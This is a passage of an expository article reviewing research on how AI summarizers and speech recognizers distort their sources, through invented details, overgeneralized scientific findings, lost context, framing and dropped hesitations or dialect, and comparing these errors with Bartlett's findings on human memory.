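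Later models make far fewer errors. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 412 summaries by models, including GPT-5, that were instructed to rely only on the passage. Two graduate students labelled all 2,044 sentences, searching the web when one went beyond the source. On average, 15 percent of sentences were unfaithful, and most of these added something unsupported instead of contradicting the source. The rate was 3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 percent for GPT-5 and 32 percent for the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

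The same errors produce a lower rate when counted per sentence than per summary. If 6 percent of sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, about 27 percent of five-sentence summaries contain at least one. If errors cluster in certain summaries, the share is smaller.

Conversations seem harder to summarize, or at least annotators have judged those summaries more strictly. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3 percent of the summaries, though they also counted errors such as putting two turns in the wrong order. In 20.8 percent, the summary stated as fact something a speaker had said.

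The highest recent figures come from film synopses that models wrote from subtitles. In *CineSubBench* (2026), an automatic evaluator labeled 79.7 percent of synopses as missing a major event and 71.1 percent as containing an invented one. No person confirmed these labels. The evaluator also compared each synopsis with a reference text, which may include events that viewers see on screen but no character mentions. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a model summarizes a document that contains everything the summary needs.

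Omissions are harder to count, because every summary has to leave something out. Ramnath and colleagues found that 29.7 percent of the summaries skipped an entire turn of the conversation and 73.4 percent missed some detail, though they call the stricter count unrealistic. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) instead have a model break the document into assertions and write questions about them. A summary's distortion is the number of those questions that can't be answered from it.

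They compare this loss with the fewest words that could have preserved the same number of assertions. Suppose three assertions take 6, 9 and 15 words to state, with one question for each. Preserving any two takes at least 15 words, so a 25-word summary that answers only two of the questions is ten words longer than necessary. They also group the questions into levels, to distinguish losing a main point from losing a minor detail. If one of the questions were about Marta's keys, this method would detect that the summary left them out, but it cannot penalize the invented accident.

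### How do automatic checkers work?

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often use programs. One kind is a classifier trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Another kind generates questions that the summary answers, tries to answer them from the source, and compares the two sets of answers. More recently, researchers have given a language model the source, the summary and a definition of faithfulness, and asked it whether the summary is faithful.

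Maynez and colleagues found that scores from an implication classifier correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43. The correlation was at most 0.20 for ROUGE, a common measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, and 0.04 for their question-based checker.

Language models now do better, although they still miss a lot. Ding and colleagues scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 82.5 percent. It caught 71 percent of the unfaithful sentences, and about 30 percent of the sentences it flagged were actually faithful. MiniCheck 7B, a smaller model trained specifically for this task, scored 60.8 percent. GPT-5's score may be somewhat too high, because the annotators rechecked their labels wherever GPT-5 or any of four other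 models disagreed with them.

These scores exclude sentences on which people might disagree. One article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows that the jacket goes to the winner, but the article does not explain this. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the source implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Such sentences made up about 9 percent of the total, and the language models used as checkers mostly labelled them faithful.

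Checkers also have trouble with small changes of meaning. In the study of conversations, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had balanced accuracies of only 55 and 52 percent at detecting summaries in which a changed word or phrase altered what a speaker meant. They reached about 73 percent at detecting explanations that the summary had added. The annotators applied a fairly strict standard for changed meaning, which may account for some of the disagreement between them and the models.

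### Which way do the errors lean?

The best evidence that errors lean towards the plausible comes from an older study of everyday conversations. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had two linguists mark the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca 13B. One of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. About 38 percent were "circumstantial inferences", which the conversation suggests but does not directly support. The figure was 1 percent for BART, an earlier model trained specifically to summarize.

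In one conversation, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably right. In another, Cameron tells Peyton, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, although people also call their partners "honey".

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of the summaries. GPT-4 made fewer errors than BART, and about 23 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. More than half of BART's errors were logical, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, and these don't necessarily make the story more sensible. But the newer models' errors were more likely to be things a reasonable person might have guessed. Checkers were also worse at catching the newer models' errors. One that asked ChatGPT for a verdict had a balanced accuracy of 73 percent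 on the older systems' summaries but 60 percent on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca.

In most of the published examples of circumstantial inference, the summary adds a relationship between people rather than a reason for what they did. These additions fill a gap with something ordinary, as Bartlett's readers often did, but the examples do not show how often models invent motives.

Fiction provides some evidence about motives and odd details. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished stories by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B. The writers marked 104 faithfulness errors, of which 23 misstated a character's feelings and 15 a cause. One writer meant the line "The cold settled into me" to convey that the narrator had died on a mountain top. In the summary, the narrator decided to stay there.

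Some summaries also normalized the stories. One left out the narrator's attraction to a character named Arkady and gave a conventional reading of the relationship instead. A writer complained of a "hypernormative interpretive framework" in another summary. These cases are the closest parallel to Bartlett's finding that people replace the unfamiliar with the familiar, but Subbiah and colleagues did not count them separately. A summary can also misstate a cause without making the story more sensible.

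False links can make factual texts neater too. One article that Ding and colleagues used describes a day of golf with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. Camilo Villegas scored two of them, and a model's summary said he "stole the show by scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". The summary wrongly credits the record to Villegas alone, which makes a better story than a coincidence involving several players.

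Nobody seems to have counted how often an added reason makes a source seem more sensible than it was, and the usual categories are too broad to show this. Ramnath and colleagues have a category for added explanations, but it includes definitions and corrections as well as reasons for what a speaker said. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) describes a category for wrong links between statements, but it covers errors about time as well as cause.

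Summaries can also make an event harder to understand than it was in the source by leaving out its cause. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) examined claims in story summaries on which readers could reasonably disagree. Vague or misleading wording was the most common problem, but some claims included a small assumed detail that the story never stated, and others skipped important causes of an event. Counting only the reasons that summaries add would miss these omissions.

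### Scientific findings lose their limits

Researchers have measured the direction of the errors more systematically for summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can turn a result about particular patients into a statement about patients in general, put a past result into the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation.

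One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Broadening a finding in this way differs from inflating its certainty, because a summary can keep a "may" and still apply the finding to too many people.

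The table shows how often newer models broadened or narrowed the conclusions of 100 medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Broader than the abstract | Narrower than the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 3% |

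Random mistakes would be split more evenly between broadening and narrowing the conclusions. In the main analysis, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064). The older Claude 2 was the only model that did not tend to broaden conclusions. In a larger set of 200 abstracts, it broadened 5 percent and narrowed 6.5 percent.

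Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened fewer abstracts with this instruction (8 percent). Setting the temperature to 0 rather than 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent.

Human experts did not show the same tendency. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, had already summarized. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in their summaries as in the experts'. The difference in frequency was smaller than this ratio of odds. If half of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, 83 percent of the models' summaries would. Experts who write for other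 doctors also set a high standard, and university press offices might do worse.

Some broader conclusions wouldn't mislead a reader. Someone who changes "reduced" to "reduces" may only be following a common style for summaries, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified each generalization. But the dulaglutide summary could affect a treatment decision. It also makes the finding simpler and more useful than the abstract did, without adding a reason for the result. So the errors have a clear direction, but they aren't rationalizations.

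### Accurate summaries can change a decision

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this with 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large American companies. They had models compress each document into 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the original or the bullet points and estimated how likely the share price was to fall, stay roughly level or rise in the next quarter.

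When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the bullet points, the most probable outcome changed for 31.5 percent of filings and 24.9 percent of calls. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model does not always give the same answer twice, but rereading the original changed the outcome for only 7.0 percent of filings and 5.7 percent of calls. For filings, the summaries shifted an average of about 15 percentage points of probability between outcomes, compared with 5 points for rereading.

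The bullet points mostly kept the main results and dropped the context needed to interpret them. Facts that gave context, such as caveats, comparisons and causes, fell from 25 percent of the facts in the filings to 9 percent in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a decision, this restored the original decision in 37 percent of filings, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Asking for context in the original prompt reduced the share of changed decisions from 31.5 to 21.2 percent for filings, but only from 24.9 to 22.1 percent for calls.

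The lost context included the causes of a company's results, so this is almost the opposite of rationalization. Whether the summaries leaned towards good or bad news varied by model, with some shifting decisions towards a rise in the share price and others towards a fall.

In one call, managers at Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from the Golden Dome missile defence project was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that they could not rule out further problems with older programmes. GPT-5.4 mini's summary listed Golden Dome as one of the "main new upside" items and omitted the warning. Gemini predicted from this summary that the share price would rise, but predicted from the full transcript that it would stay roughly level. No human investors took part, so the experiment does not show how often people would change their minds.

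Framing, or choosing what to emphasize, can also change how a reader interprets events. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared summaries from 27 systems with the BBC's own one-sentence summaries. In one case, the BBC reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One system's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries can be compatible with the facts, but the word "scandal" also conveys disapproval.

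Pastorino and Moosavi used three language models as a jury to label 15,499 summaries as framed or not. An expert checked 320 of them and agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had called unframed. If the jury labels a share p of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is therefore

framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

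so a system with 60 percent of its summaries labelled framed gets a corrected rate of about 53 percent. By this measure, the BBC framed about 53 percent of its political summaries and 31 percent of those on health and science. Many of the larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded these rates. The expert checked only summaries written by models, however, and the same correction may not suit those written by journalists.

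Framing includes loaded words and selective emphasis as well as assigning a cause or blame. A high framing rate therefore shows that summaries promote a particular interpretation, but not necessarily that they explain something the source left unexplained. Models trained on the BBC summaries framed less than the same models without that training, which suggests that much of the tendency is a learned style.

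### When is an inference acceptable?

Readers often want a summary to help them understand its source. People who know each other leave out what they both take for granted, so a stranger may need some of it filled in to follow their conversation. Ferracane and colleagues therefore regard some circumstantial inferences as reasonable. Maynez and colleagues also defend additions that improve a summary, provided they are true given the document and relevant background knowledge.

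The green jacket meets this condition because anyone can look up what it means, and in an article about golf there is no serious alternative. Marta's accident doesn't meet it, because she might have left the keys for someone to collect or wanted to get rid of them, and nobody could look up the real reason. When several explanations fit the source equally well, giving just one of them in a summary is invention, however sensible it sounds.

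The risk also depends on what the summary is for. Calling Johnny "their son" does no harm if the reader only wants to know who will pick him up, but it could matter a great deal in a custody dispute. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a doctor and patient discussing blood sugar, where a summary that infers diabetes is much riskier than one that guesses at a family relationship.

Records need a stricter rule, because their readers need to know what a person said, not just what was probably true. If a witness mentions only a man in a green jacket, a summary that says she identified a Masters champion is unfaithful, even if the man was one. The summary can include the inference if it keeps her words and labels the inference as an addition. Where there is no good inference to offer, a summary can say that the source doesn't explain something, for example that Marta put her keys in a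 litter bin and the passage gives no reason.

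## Does automatic transcription also replace speech with what was expected?

People usually check a summary of an interview against the transcript, so they can easily miss errors in the transcript. A transcript is also a retelling, because a person or a program has to decide which words were spoken and whether to write down an "um", a false start or a phrase that isn't standard English. Products that write medical notes or police reports build on the output of these programs, which are called speech recognizers.

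Recognizers fail in three main ways. They may write words when nobody is speaking, replace a spoken word with a more expected one, or remove hesitations and dialect. Expectation plays some part in each, but not all of them resemble the changes Bartlett's readers made.

### How a recognizer uses expectation

Older recognizers applied the same rule as the listener who hears "bear" at the farmers' market and concludes "pear". For each possible sequence of words, they calculated

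P(words | audio) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words)

P(audio | words) is the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words, and P(words) is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the two sides aren't equal until each product is divided by the sum of all the products, as in the pear example.

*How to Recognize New Words* (2026) mentions that "Far East" and "forest" sound alike. Suppose someone says "Far East" in a talk about hiking, where the system gives "forest" a prior of 0.95 and "Far East" 0.05. The table uses invented figures for how well the sound fits each phrase.

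| Recording | Fit with "Far East" | Fit with "forest" | Resulting probability of "Far East" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.01 | 83% |
| Muffled | 0.50 | 0.30 | 8% |
| No usable sound | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5% |

With a clear recording, the system gets the phrase right even though the prior favors "forest". The muffled recording still fits "Far East" better, but not by enough to outweigh the prior, so the system writes "forest". Without usable sound, the result depends only on the prior. The prior can also help the system get the phrase right. If the talk were about trade in the Pacific and the prior for "Far East" were 0.9, the phrase would have a probability of 94 percent with the same muffled recording.

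Newer recognizers no longer calculate the two terms separately. A single network writes the transcript one token at a time, and the probability of the whole transcript is the product of these steps:

P(words | audio) = P(word 1 | audio) × P(word 2 | word 1, audio) × …

The network predicts each word from the earlier words as well as the sound, so it learns which words usually follow which. OpenAI's Whisper learned this from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. The latest recognizers feed the processed sound into a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

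This knowledge seems to help a great deal. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognizers on sentences that people in the United States had read into their phones. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) of 32.2 percent. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on a language model, had a rate of 4.7 percent, and adding a strong echo raised it only to 5.0. But the systems also differ in their training recordings, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the language model.

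### Words written where nobody spoke

The best-known evidence of invented speech comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested the Whisper service on interviews in which people talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut recordings of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran each one through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had said. They found invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

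One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper turned this into "Take the bread and add butter" and added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In May, it continued with sticks dipped in egg wash instead. Both transcripts read like part of a recipe, and neither mentions peanut butter.

Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 percent of these as harmful. The harmful ones included descriptions of violence, made-up illnesses, names of people the speaker had never mentioned, and directions to visit a website.

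Invention was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7 percent of segments, compared with 1.2 percent for the others). Their segments were also 41 percent silence or background noise on average, compared with 15 percent for the other speakers. A statistical analysis that accounted for age, education and other differences also linked longer pauses to invention. But pauses are only part of the explanation, because among speakers with aphasia, segments with inventions had only slightly more non-speech than those without (42.4 percent compared with 40.6 percent).

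The formula makes the link with pauses plausible, because silence fits no word better than another and the output then depends on patterns the network learned in training. Several transcripts ended with thanks to the audience for watching, which Koenecke and colleagues connect with OpenAI's use of YouTube videos.

The recipe looks like the work of a schema, since it fits a puzzling phrase about bread into a familiar kind of text. But the thanks to viewers after Cinderella has danced with the prince don't help her story make sense. Most of the published examples of Whisper's inventions explain nothing, unlike the reasons Bartlett's readers added to what they had read. If the thanks really come from videos, though, the inventions do depend on the system's background, which is the last of the six marks.

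Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through two Google systems and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable invented speech. The comparison favoured the competitors, because the researchers had picked those segments for Whisper's failures. It shows that this kind of failure was avoidable, but the other services might have produced invented speech elsewhere. Whisper had improved by December 2023, but its transcripts of 12 of the 187 segments still contained invented speech.

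A speech recognizer that can no longer use the sound does not necessarily invent a plausible sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped the last of the 17 or 18 blocks that process the sound in each of two recognizers. One then produced mostly garbled fragments, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air", and the other mostly repeated itself. A language model judged 354 outputs from this and other interventions and classed none as a fluent invention. However, some of the 354 came from control runs in which skipping a middle block left the transcript on topic. Both recognizers were small and had learned only from transcribed speech, so a system built on a large language model might react differently.

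The evidence on whether stronger language models invent more is mixed. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30 percent of each recording in short chunks, Whisper-small, the smallest of the three Whisper versions they tested, inserted 51,797 extra words, 86 percent of them in repetitive loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted 1,353. But in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) enlarged a recognizer's language model from 135 million parameters to 1.7 billion, keeping the recognizer's design the same, and their measure of invented words rose from 8.7 to 12.8 percent, even though the word error rate fell from 6.6 to 4.7 percent. Only the direction of that rise is informative, because they define the measure as a share of the words spoken, yet for the smallest model it is more than ten times the rate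 of all inserted words.

Yan and colleagues also examined the network's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of its input. In a simpler version of their recognizer, the deeper layers drew more on the sound when the word was real, but every layer drew almost entirely on text when the word was invented. Adding components that tied the words more closely to the sound cut their measure of invention from 52.0 to 8.7, which suggests that neglect of the sound was part of the cause. Ginjala and colleagues likewise found that recognizers which compressed the sound heavily tended to fall into loops, even if they were built on a language model. The amount of sound information that reaches the language model may therefore matter as much as the model's size.

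An obvious remedy is to cut silence from the recording before transcription, but this can also remove speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested this with 16 whispered messages from one speaker. When a program discarded apparent silence before Whisper transcribed the messages, the word error rate rose from 10.1 to 51.4 percent. Cutting silence isn't clearly an improvement for a record, because a reader may notice that a sentence about egg wash is out of place, but nothing in a transcript shows where a whispered sentence is missing.

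### A likelier word in place of the spoken one

The closest match to Bartlett's findings is an error that Ginjala and colleagues found in a transcript of Indian-accented English. The speaker suggested that someone should "grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "go and see what happens". The phrases share some sounds, and Whisper turned strange advice into a commonplace remark, much as Bartlett's participants turned seal hunting into fishing.

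Such errors were not typical. In 511 recordings of Indian-accented speech, the same version of Whisper inserted 495 extra words, but only about 9 percent changed the meaning. Most of the others were repetition loops or small grammatical words. Similar-sounding replacements can also be stranger than the original. In one example from Sayed and colleagues, the speaker mentioned things about birds that "look like a dinosaur", but the transcript had things about "her" that look like "a diamond sword".

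*Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias* (2026) tests the effect of expectation more directly, using models meant to detect language learners' mispronounced sounds. When the prompt included the standard pronunciation, the models tended to report that instead of the learner's. This still happened to some extent when the prompt also marked where the mistakes were. Poor audio can't be the whole explanation, because adding the standard pronunciation to the prompt drew the models away from the recording.

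Speech recognizers built on language models also make errors that have no obvious counterpart in Bartlett's experiments. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*. The recognizer may translate part of a sentence that mixes Chinese and English, obey a spoken "please translate" instead of writing it down, repeat itself, or drop most of what the person said. The researchers collected these failures on purpose, so their data don't show how common such errors are.

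Kuang and colleagues' remedy shows why a recognizer can't ignore expectation. At each step, it considers only tokens that are at least 55 percent as probable as the top choice, then picks the one that best fits the sound. When they chose tokens by their measure of fit with the sound alone, the word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points, mostly because the recognizer inserted extra words. The remedy removed between 39 and 57 percent of the failures, depending on the recognizer, but removing a failure didn't necessarily make the transcript right. Of 3,997 outputs that had changed enough to pass an automatic detector, only 28.8 percent were faithful to the speech, and 52 percent contained ordinary recognition errors instead.

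People also replace what they can't quite hear. Meylan and colleagues passed 40 spoken sentences along chains of listeners, using 266 online participants. Each person heard a recording against background noise, repeated it aloud for the next person and typed out what they had said. One chain began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it". Several people later, the sentence described teeth breaking because the food had become hard. Then "her teeth" became "her key", which broke off in a car and later in a lock. After further retellings, the key opened the lock, and the chain ended with "the key to it is upholding the law".

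Each version sounds somewhat like the one before, and a key that opens a lock is more ordinary than one that breaks in it. Across the experiment, people were more likely to change a word if it was rare or improbable in its context. The sentences also became more probable along the chains, as measured by several statistical models of English.

Speech recognizers can show the same pattern. Meylan and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which two recognizers made more errors on improbable words. They also cite a 2018 comparison in which newer recognizers made errors similar to people's. Many of the remaining differences involved hesitations and responses such as "mm-hmm".

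### Leaving out the hesitations

Recognizers often omit hesitations even though their sound has reached the network. *UMAI* (Kim, 2026) found that Qwen3-ASR transcribed only 201 of the 3,067 instances (6.6 percent) of "uh" and "um" in a set of recorded meetings. Kim then built a small statistical tool that reads the network's internal values and leaves the recognizer's words unchanged. With the tool's additions, the transcripts contained 74 percent of the hesitations, and 93 percent of the hesitations they marked were real. The tool learned from labelled examples, so it may be combining information in a way the recognizer never does. But the result would be hard to explain if the network had failed to register the sounds.

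The omissions probably come from the training transcripts. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) reports that most large collections consist of edited, fluent text. Others mix edited and word-for-word transcripts without labeling which is which. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of the two. When between 15 and 85 percent of the transcripts were word for word, the recognizer wrote down hesitations only some of the time, and users could not control when.

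Wagner and colleagues largely solved the problem by training a few extra tags that specify either style, leaving the original network unchanged. Training on English examples alone raised the score for detecting hesitations and repetitions in German from 10 to 79 percent. The network could evidently produce both kinds of transcript but had no signal for which to write.

Some current products offer this choice, and the tidy version can look more accurate. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 106 scripted messages aloud, then compared the transcripts with the script. In a quiet room, Google's Gemini had a word error rate of 6.9 percent by default and 3.9 percent with its clean-up mode on. For ElevenLabs, the rate fell from 12.8 to 5.1 percent. But the script is what the speaker meant to say, and the speaker departed from it in 85 of the messages, for example by repeating or correcting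 words. Someone dictating an email will want the intended message, but a record of testimony has to contain the words actually spoken.

Tidying a transcript can remove information as well as noise. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) tested programs that identify what a remark does in a conversation, such as answering or agreeing. In one collection of conversations, cleaning the transcripts made most of these programs less accurate, mainly because it removed short responses from listeners. In an interview, "uh-huh" may be the whole answer. And if a witness says "at six, no, um, seven", a transcript that gives only "at seven" makes her sound more certain than she was, even though no "may" or "perhaps" has been removed.

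Dropping an "um" hardly resembles schema-driven change, since a program could do it with a list of sounds to delete, without guessing what the speaker means. It is closer to the learned habits of style that affect how models handle hedges.

### Dialect and the court record

Human transcribers also have trouble with speech they don't expect, as a study of Philadelphia court reporters shows. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how well the reporters transcribed African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. According to a shorter account by Jones and Kalbfeld, 27 reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, heard sentences read by nine native speakers of the dialect. They heard each sentence twice, and they said the sound was better than in court.

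The reporters' certification requires 95 percent accuracy, but the tests mainly use the speech of lawyers and judges. In the study, the reporters got 82.9 percent of the words right and transcribed 59.5 percent of the sentences without a mistake. In 31 percent of cases, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. When asked to paraphrase the sentences, the reporters did so correctly only about a third of the time. Some wrote down every word correctly but misunderstood the sentence.

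The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) describes how court reporters transcribed the sentence "That cop partner been got transferred", where a stressed "been" means that the transfer happened a good while ago. One reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred." The reporter had replaced an unrecognized grammatical form with a familiar name, which is replacement by the familiar in Bartlett's sense. The transcript lost the time of the transfer and gained a name that nobody had mentioned. But other errors made no sense. One reporter turned "He don't eat meat" into "He's bindling me", which nobody would expect to hear in English.

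Automatic recognizers do worse with some speakers too, but expectations about words can't explain all of the difference. In Ginjala and colleagues' comparison, all nine recognizers made the most errors with Black speakers. Even Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, had an error rate of 41.6 percent for Black speakers and 26.3 percent for white speakers. Everyone read the same sentences, so the gap must come from things like pronunciation, recording conditions and the voices in the training data. For the same reason, the test can't show how recognizers handle dialect grammar, where a language model's expectations would be most likely to interfere. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that such expectations favour dominant ways of speaking and pull others towards them. This is plausible given how the systems learn, but the paper doesn't measure it.

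If a recognizer turns dialect into standard English, it reshapes one group's speech to fit another group's patterns, which is closer to Bartlett's conventionalization than removing an "um" is. This can happen even when the meaning survives, as when "he don't" becomes "he doesn't". The effect may also depend on a setting the speaker never sees. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in two languages and set the recognizers to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and one version of Whisper lost the non-English part in 86 to 99 percent of the recordings, compared with 33 to 46 percent when both languages were selected. Three other systems lost it in at most 20 percent even with only English selected.

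## Do the resemblances come from the same cause?

A speech recognizer working from a muffled recording is missing part of its source, much as Bartlett's readers were when they wrote down "The War of the Ghosts" from memory. A model that summarizes a report still has the whole text and could copy any sentence from it. If its summary leaves out strange details or adds reasons the report doesn't give, ordinary forgetting can't be the cause.

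Bartlett's readers had only their memory to work from. A model may make the same error for a different reason, and the remedy depends on the cause. Giving models the source again should help if they go wrong because part of it is missing, but if the instruction or the training is responsible, they will make the same errors even with the full source available.

### The case for a shared cause

The best argument for a shared cause is that people and models both learn which words and events usually go together, and both rely on these regularities where the source leaves a gap or the task leaves a choice. This argument doesn't require a model to forget anything. Both also change the material more when the task gives them more freedom. People kept less of a story when retelling it for a friend than for a police officer, and models drifted further when they continued a text than when they rephrased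 it.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that any memory organized by meaning, in a brain or a computer, will produce false memories. It uses a word-list test in which people study words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later "remember" the word "sleep", which was not on the list.

Barman and colleagues gave the test to a simple retrieval program that represents each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. It accepts a test word if it is similar enough to the stored ones. At a threshold that rejected every unrelated word, the program still accepted 58 percent of the missing related words. They put the figure for people at about 55 percent.

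A second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (2026) by Barman, Starenky and colleagues, proves why this happens. Suppose that the numbers for "sleep" are a weighted average of the numbers for the studied words. For the kind of score these programs use, the score of an average is the average of the scores:

score(sleep) = a₁ × score(bed) + a₂ × score(rest) + a₃ × score(dream)

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. If the weights are equal and the three studied words score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, "sleep" scores 0.90, so any threshold that accepts all three studied words also accepts "sleep". Real words only come close to such an average, but the proof still works if the gap is smaller than the margin by which the studied words pass.

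The proof is more convincing than the match between 58 and 55 percent, because the program's rate depends on the threshold and another study found a human rate of 70 percent. A different program that also stores words by meaning accepted only 21 percent. More importantly, a language model with the list in its prompt accepted none of the missing words. "Sleep" was still close to the studied words in the model's internal numbers, but the model could check the list.

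### Can a model remember a word that was never there?

Two studies that gave language models the word-list test seem to disagree. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models made almost no false identifications. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reported false recognition like people's. A third study, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), also tested models after removing their access to the exact words.

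| Study and model | What the model had when it answered | Missing related words accepted | Unrelated or other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Langis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | The full lists | 1.1% | 0% |
| De Langis and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | The full lists | 20.2% | 0% |
| Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | The full lists | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Afendulev and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B | The full list | 0% | 0% |
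| Afendulev and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B | Only a compressed state | 89% | 1% |

The two 2025 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4.1 accepted missing related words about twice as often as other missing words. People also accept the related words more often, but at a far higher rate than GPT-4.1, which accepted about one of the eight in each test. The two smaller open-weight models that Cao and colleagues tested rejected every missing word.

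The tasks also differed. De Langis and colleagues put 12 lists in the first message of a chat and then asked about 168 words, one per message, using 30 variations of the prompt. Cao and colleagues used eight lists and a 48-word test, and told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment. That instruction may have prompted human-like answers.

Cao and colleagues found no effect of list position, although people tend to recall the first and last words of a list best. But the test was too easy to show whether position affects the model's memory, because GPT-4.1 recognized every studied word in the 12-word lists. Recognition tests also usually show a weaker position effect in people than free recall does.

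A harder test by Cao and colleagues did produce errors. GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then had to distinguish real pairs from false recombinations. When each object and location appeared in only one pair, it accepted 17 percent of the recombinations. When each appeared in 20 pairs, it accepted 53 percent, while still recognizing nearly all the real pairs. People also make more false identifications as the number of associations rises. So a model can confuse familiar parts of a source even when the source is in its input. In a long interview, the equivalent error would be to attribute a real remark to the wrong person.

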